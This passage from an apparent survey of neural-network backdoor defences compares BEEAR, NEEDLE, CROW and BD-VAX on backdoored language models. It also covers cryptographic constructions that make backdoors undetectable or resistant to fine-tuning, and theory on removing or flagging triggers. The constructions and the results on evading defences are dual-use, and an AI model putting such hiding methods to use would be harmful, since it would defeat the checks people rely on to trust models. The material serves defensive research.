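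The survey also applied BEEAR to models that refuse too often. BEEAR's outer step rewards refusals, so it is a poor match for an attack meant to increase them. The survey reports little benefit on two Llama models but unexpected reductions of 39.0 points on AdvBench and 52.9 on HarmBench for Qwen3-4B. These reductions are probably weak evidence about over-refusal, because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which a good model should refuse. The test wouldn't show whether the repaired model still refused harmless ones. The attack also used no trigger, so it is ordinary data poisoning rather than a backdoor in the usual sense.

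An attack called EmbedX is a more serious challenge. The attacker first optimises a vector to act as the trigger, fine-tunes the model to respond to it, and then adjusts the embeddings of several ordinary tokens so that each sets off the backdoor. Extra constraints during training limit how the trigger disturbs the model's internal signals. In the EmbedX paper's own tests, as reported in the survey, BEEAR lowered the ASR only from 100% to 82% against this version. Without the constraints, BEEAR lowered it to 44.5%.

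The constraints evidently help the attacker, but they can't be the whole explanation, because 44.5% is also far above what BEEAR left in its original tests. In the survey's version, EmbedX changes the labels that a model gives to film reviews and news articles. If the test that produced the 44.5% used similar tasks, BEEAR's search for harmful compliance would have targeted the wrong behaviour. EmbedX's inventors also ran that test themselves, and they had no reason to tune BEEAR carefully. Zeng, Sun and colleagues had expected that an attacker might evade BEEAR by making the shift in the activations less uniform.

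### What a known trigger adds

If the trigger causes a nearly uniform shift, a defender who knows the trigger can measure that shift instead of searching for it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses this to repair a model without any training. Its method, NEEDLE, changes the weights so that the network can no longer write anything along the backdoor's direction.

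For each layer, the defender computes a backdoor direction $b$ much as Abad and colleagues do, from the difference between the average activations with and without the trigger, but first removes the part that lies along the ordinary average. Simply deleting this direction made the model less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, from refused and answered harmful requests. It then edits each matrix $W$ that writes into the activations:

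$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b .$$

Here $u$ is the component of the backdoor direction $b$ orthogonal to the refusal directions. The edited matrix's output has no component along $b$, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that refusal is the direction $(1,0)$, the backdoor direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, and the layer writes $(1,0)$, a pure refusal signal. Deleting the backdoor direction outright gives $(0.64,-0.48)$, which loses 36% of the refusal signal. NEEDLE's edit uses $u=(0,0.8)$ and gives $(1,-0.75)$, which keeps the full refusal signal and has no component along $(0.6,0.8)$. However, it changes the second coordinate more, and this change grows as the two directions get closer. If the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and no such edit would exist.

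NEEDLE applies the edit from layer 12 to layer 34, recomputes the activations after each layer, and makes a small further correction for the effect of earlier edits on refusals. In a test on one backdoor, deleting the direction without protecting refusals raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8 points.

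Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor used one of two triggers to make the model write "You are stupid!", refuse harmless requests, or insert a fake secret key into code. The comparison included two defences that do not need to know the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers pointing in similar directions. BD-VAX creates additional backdoored versions of the model, uses the differences in their weights to find suspicious components, suppresses those, and then fine-tunes. Like Locphylax, it plants backdoors to locate the unknown one.

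| Defence | Knows the trigger | Gemma ASR | Gemma KL | Gemma harmful answers | Qwen ASR | Qwen KL | Qwen harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 99.50% | | | 99.08% | | |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 0.03 | +3.95 | 5.00% | 0.11 | −3.74 |
| Ordinary unlearning | Yes | 29.42% | 0.50 | +5.96 | 29.58% | 0.55 | +3.44 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | 0.54 | +1.44 | 65.42% | 0.57 | −2.43 |
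| CROW | No | 5.00% | 0.64 | +19.78 | 63.25% | 0.38 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 0.73 | +6.49 | 27.75% | 0.69 | +1.35 |

The harmful-answer columns give the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The KL columns give the average per-token KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the repair, measured on clean prompts.

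NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and disturbed the model least. But it was given the trigger and its insertion position, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is a large advantage over CROW and BD-VAX. They did not test NEEDLE with a trigger recovered by another method. They also describe BEEAR but left it out of the experiments, so the table doesn't show whether knowing the trigger works better than a well-aimed search of the activations.

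CROW and BD-VAX, the two defences that did not use the trigger, each had a clear weakness. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but it reduced the model's performance on ability tests by an average of 14.8% and made it much less safe. On Qwen it left most of the backdoors working. BD-VAX did less harm but left an average ASR of 28% to 38%. Both results come from a paper proposing a rival method and may understate what the defences could achieve with careful tuning.

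NEEDLE's advantage over ordinary unlearning, which was also given the trigger, is partly an effect of the training data. Ordinary unlearning left an ASR of 84% to 92% on the secret-key backdoor and at most 1% on the others, where NEEDLE did worse, averaging 2.5% on Gemma and 7.5% on Qwen. The attackers had trained the secret-key backdoor to respond only to requests for code, so the general prompts used for unlearning would rarely have set it off, even with the trigger inserted. For this backdoor, NEEDLE measured the direction with coding prompts. A defender who unlearned the trigger on coding prompts might have done just as well.

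NEEDLE's more convincing advantage is that it has smaller side effects. For backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, ordinary unlearning raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, probably because it taught the model to refuse less in general, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. These backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen, which is expected when the backdoor direction lies close to the refusal directions.

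The average drop in harmful answers on Qwen comes from one backdoor, where they fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five, they rose by an average of 1.2 points. The KL figures measure how much the output probabilities changed, not whether the model got worse. BD-VAX and fine-tuning on clean data both shifted the probabilities far more than NEEDLE did, yet slightly improved the models' scores on tests of ability. A small KL divergence from a backdoored model is therefore reassuring mainly if the model was otherwise worth preserving.

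NEEDLE supports the single-direction picture better than the plots in *BEEAR* do, because removing one direction per layer was enough to stop most of the backdoors. Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether further fine-tuning or a few poisoned examples would bring the backdoors back.

### Describing the behaviour instead of the trigger

BEEAR and targeted LAT don't need the trigger because the defender specifies the behavior it causes. This specification can be quite loose. For refusal backdoors, the word "Sure" was enough for BEEAR, and LAT worked with harmful answers unrelated to the backdoored models. In both cases, though, the defender had guessed the attacker's goal correctly.

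Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that BEEAR may do little if the defender guesses the wrong goal, training against harmful compliance in general when the attacker wants the model to produce a particular web address. They did not test such a case. For their one backdoor with a different goal, insecure code, they gave the defence matching examples of insecure code. A defender worried about several behaviours could repeat the repair for each, but each would need its own set of good and bad answers, and nobody has measured what repeated repairs would do to the model.

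Training without a description of the unwanted behaviour doesn't work well at present. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT, which omits the description, did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreak attacks and much worse against others. CROW and BD-VAX don't require knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and their results in the NEEDLE comparison were unreliable.

Trigger recovery usually has a similar requirement, because SANDE, DBS and most other searches for a text trigger also start from some idea of what the trigger does. A defender who can name the feared behaviour therefore loses little by searching the activations, apart from the chance to inspect the trigger. If the behaviour is unknown, the defender has to use methods such as *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which searches the model's memorised text.

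## Backdoors that no search can find

The defences described so far depend on the backdoor leaving a trace that an optimiser can follow, such as an unusually small mask or a shift in the activations. An attacker who builds the model or edits its weights can avoid leaving such traces. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

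### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. For every group, the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even and compares the result with the secret bit. If all $n$ groups match, the network outputs the answer that the attacker encoded in another input value instead of its normal answer.

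The attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. Anyone else would have to guess, and with $n$ groups an input passes by accident with probability $2^{-n}$. With 100 groups, a defender who tried a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years on average to find one that passes.

The weakness of the checksum is that the network contains the secret bits, so a defender who reads the weights can learn them. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The network needs only the public key. If $h$ is the original classifier, with answers $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored one is

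$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^{y} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is most of the input, $y$ is one bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ is the part of the input that can hold a signature. In a loan application, $y$ and $\sigma$ could be the least significant digits of the amount requested.

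The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them. Given that assumption, the construction works for any classifier, and no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, even if it can read all the weights. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so a defender who inspects the network may recognise it. The backdoor is therefore undetectable only to someone limited to queries.

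### What each route would find

Neural Cleanse would still return a mask for each label, but the masks would be like those it returns for the clean classifier. Each input needs its own signature, so there is no single pattern to recover, and finding a trigger for even one input would mean forging a signature.

Worst-case training fails for a similar reason. For every perturbation $\delta$ that the search can feasibly reach,

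$$\tilde h(x+\delta)=h(x+\delta),$$

so the loss and its gradient are the same as for the clean classifier. A perturbation that matches 99 of 100 checksum groups has no more effect than one that matches 50, which leaves the inner search nothing to climb. I-BAU would train the model against ordinary weaknesses and leave the backdoor alone.

The proof covers searches over inputs, but ANP perturbs neurons and may still expose the backdoor. Suppose one neuron adds up the matching checksum groups and fires only if the total exceeds $n-0.5$. On an ordinary input about half the groups match, so the total is about $0.5n$. With a budget of 0.4, ANP can raise this to $0.7n$ and lower the threshold to about $0.6n$, so the neuron fires without a trigger. The search might miss this perturbation, because the neuron's output stays at zero until the perturbation is large enough. An attacker could probably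 design a check that is harder to activate this way.

### A backdoor hidden in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built backdoors that a defender cannot detect even with all the weights and the training data. These constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. In one, each hidden unit computes $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$ for an input $x$, where $g$ is a random vector and $b$ a random number. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs into a yes-or-no answer.

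The attacker runs the training honestly but tampers with the random number generator. They choose a secret vector $s$ and draw each $g$ so that $g\cdot s$ is very close to $k+\tfrac12$ for some whole number $k$. Adding $s$ to an input then gives

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+s)+b)\big)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)+(2k+1)\pi\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big).$$

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the answer flips. To anyone who doesn't know $s$, the vectors $g$ look like ordinary random ones. Telling the two apart is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems too.

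This trigger is a universal perturbation, the kind that Neural Cleanse and I-BAU were designed to find. Neither can reliably find it, because a search that found such a perturbation in backdoored networks but not in clean ones would be an efficient test for the backdoor.

That argument doesn't rule out a search finding something equally damaging in both kinds of network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that for the cosine construction, someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the planted ones. Worst-case training would then have many examples to train against, but nothing would steer it towards $s$.

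An undetectable backdoor can sometimes still be removed. A defender could certainly remove this one by drawing a new hidden layer and retraining the output weights, but that amounts to training a new model, which the owner had paid someone else to do.

### Whether further training removes it

The signature check usually survives ordinary training. If it ends in a unit that outputs zero for every invalid signature, its weights receive no gradient from ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning, unlearning with a wrongly recovered trigger, and I-BAU's weight update would therefore all leave it unchanged.

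Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call persistence. They put three copies of a network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient with respect to every weight is zero. Gradient descent therefore can't change the network, whatever loss the defender uses.

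This strengthens the result for signature backdoors, because it rules out removal by accident as well as by a successful search. The threat is limited in practice, though. An owner would notice that training had no effect, and could discard two of the copies. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, which already have a zero gradient almost everywhere and are rare in modern networks. And it covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually change the network.

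A defender who had captured some triggered inputs might do better against the simpler version without the three copies, because the signature check is active on those inputs and unlearning could receive a gradient that switches the check off. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors hidden in random weights are persistent.

### Deeper networks and language models

Two papers from 2026 extend the random-weight idea to image classifiers that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained classifier and alter its last, fully connected layers. In each layer they choose a random direction with few non-zero entries and strengthen the network's response along it, so that a signal passes through the layers to the target label. They then add random noise to the altered weights. On CIFAR-10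 the ASR was 93.5% to 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this is the wrong comparison because nobody normally distributes a model with such noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise provably changes none of the model's answers, given a mild condition on its confidence, so a detector that rejected the noisy model would be rejecting a clean one. The reply is correct for a detector that must never reject a clean model. But if the noise is recognisable, a cautious buyer could refuse every model that contains it, even though this would exclude a few harmless ones.

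In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in a network's internal features, did little better than guessing. Their average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate in some settings but not in others. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on defences that neutralise backdoors without finding them. Worst-case training is an obvious candidate, particularly since the trigger in these experiments is one small pattern added to every image.

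Eggen and colleagues amplify a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart, then optimise a trigger that pushes images of one class along that direction into the other. They only conjecture that the change is undetectable. Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors in 16 settings, but this is weak evidence for the conjecture because the triggers are meant for a single source class, while the basic Neural Cleanse search looks for a pattern that works on every class.

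Their triggers also work on clean models to varying degrees. On a vision transformer, the trigger that made the model classify cars as trucks succeeded on 91% of images before the backdoor was inserted and 95% afterwards. For ships and trucks on a ResNet-18, the backdoor raised the success rate from 33% to 93%.

Eggen and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Clipping, which caps the largest weights, reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 35% in one setting and from 90% to 54% in another, with at most a 5% loss of clean accuracy. The same triggers succeeded on 27% and 49% of images in the clean models, so little of the backdoor's effect remained after clipping. Eggen and colleagues did not test worst-case training.

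Draguns and colleagues (2024) used a construction closer to the signature check for language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, they compile cryptographic operations into modules of a transformer, the network design behind these models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can make the model show the backdoor behaviour, even with full access to the weights. However, the backdoor is not fully undetectable, so a defender might notice the unusual modules without being able to activate them.

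Red-teaming and searches for trigger text would fail to find a backdoor of this kind. Perturbing the activations, as BEEAR does, might still activate it. The cryptography prevents a defender from finding an input that passes the check, but the defender can still alter the signal that the check sends to later layers. The perturbation would have to act after the check, and the defender would need to know roughly which behaviour to look for.

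Other work makes detection even harder but needs less realistic models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) hide backdoors in general networks and language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical and that even its honest models must contain scrambled programs.

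Their own construction is undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power, up to a small statistical error. It needs a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret vector $z$ such that $x$ and $x+z$ give almost the same output although the inputs are far apart. An attacker could use it to make the model treat a harmful input like a harmless one. Worst-case training doesn't address this, because it rewards a model for giving the same answer to $x$ and $x+\delta$, which is what this backdoor causes.

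### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from program self-correction, a technique from the 1980s. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, choose a random number $u$ and calculate

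$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. The inputs to $P$ are now random, so even if $P$ is always wrong on the particular pair $(x,y)$, it is probably right on these. The chance that at least one of the three steps fails is at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

A backdoored model resembles this faulty program, since it has to be accurate on ordinary inputs to pass the buyer's tests. If the correct answers follow a linear function, the defender who needs an answer for $x^*$ doesn't ask the model about $x^*$. Instead they:

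1. draw two random points that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, each distributed like an ordinary input;
2. ask the model for its answers at both points;
3. extend the line through these answers to $x^*$;
4. repeat this several times and take the median.

Suppose the correct function along one such line is $2t+1$ and $x^*$ is at $t=0$, where a backdoor makes the model answer 50 instead of 1. If the random points are at 0.8 and 0.9, the model correctly answers 2.6 and 2.8, and extending the line through these answers to $t=0$ gives 1, so the defender never sees the 50. But this extension magnifies small errors. Answers of 2.61 and 2.79 would give 1.17, so an error of 0.01 at each point becomes an error of 0.17.

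In general, the error grows in proportion to the number of input values, though a refined version of the method reduces the growth if the noise in the correct answers is benign. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input values, and the defender needs no labelled examples. Training a new linear model would need a number of examples at least proportional to the number of input values.

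Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to polynomials, where errors grow much faster. They also give a method for producing a whole clean model when the inputs are strings of bits and a few strong patterns determine the answers, as in shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The attacker's choices don't influence the resulting model, because any accurate model must contain the same strong patterns.

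This differs from worst-case training. The defender doesn't search for a damaging perturbation or change the suspect model's weights, and doesn't even need to see them. The defense makes the answers essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, rather than producing a model that withstands perturbations up to a budget. Still, it supports the view behind worst-case training that a defender doesn't have to identify the trigger.

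Randomised smoothing, the closest method to worst-case training in this literature, averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that it protects against perturbations much smaller than the noise. As with a perturbation budget, an attacker who knows the noise level can get around it with a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so averaging there still gives the wrong answer. Self-correction avoids this by querying the model at points that are usually far from the input.

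The guarantees hold only if the correct answers have a known simple form, which the defender must assume. Nobody knows such a form for recognising traffic signs or refusing harmful requests, so the method can't yet replace the repairs in the earlier sections. It shows that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but not that I-BAU or BI-BAU would remove them.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

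A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its game, the attacker picks an original function $f$ from some class, and a trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random. The attacker next picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

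The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start from a function that already had a quirk at that input and remove the quirk, and the defender couldn't tell the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender relearns the function from a small sample of the suspect model's own answers, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. They do this many times and flag the input if most of the relearned functions disagree with the suspect model. In the proof the constant is at most about 15, so with $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million,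 the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the formula then promises nothing better than guessing.

Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. If a class is efficiently learnable from examples, the same strategy gives an efficient defence. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network. This doesn't rule out defences for networks produced by ordinary training, which don't contain scrambled programs.

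For decision trees, a defender can do better than relearning the function. When inputs are uniformly random, a tree of moderate size sends most of them to shallow leaves, and an attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to use a deep leaf. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes one pass through the tree and no training examples. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defenders can exploit the internal structure of richer classes of functions in the same way.
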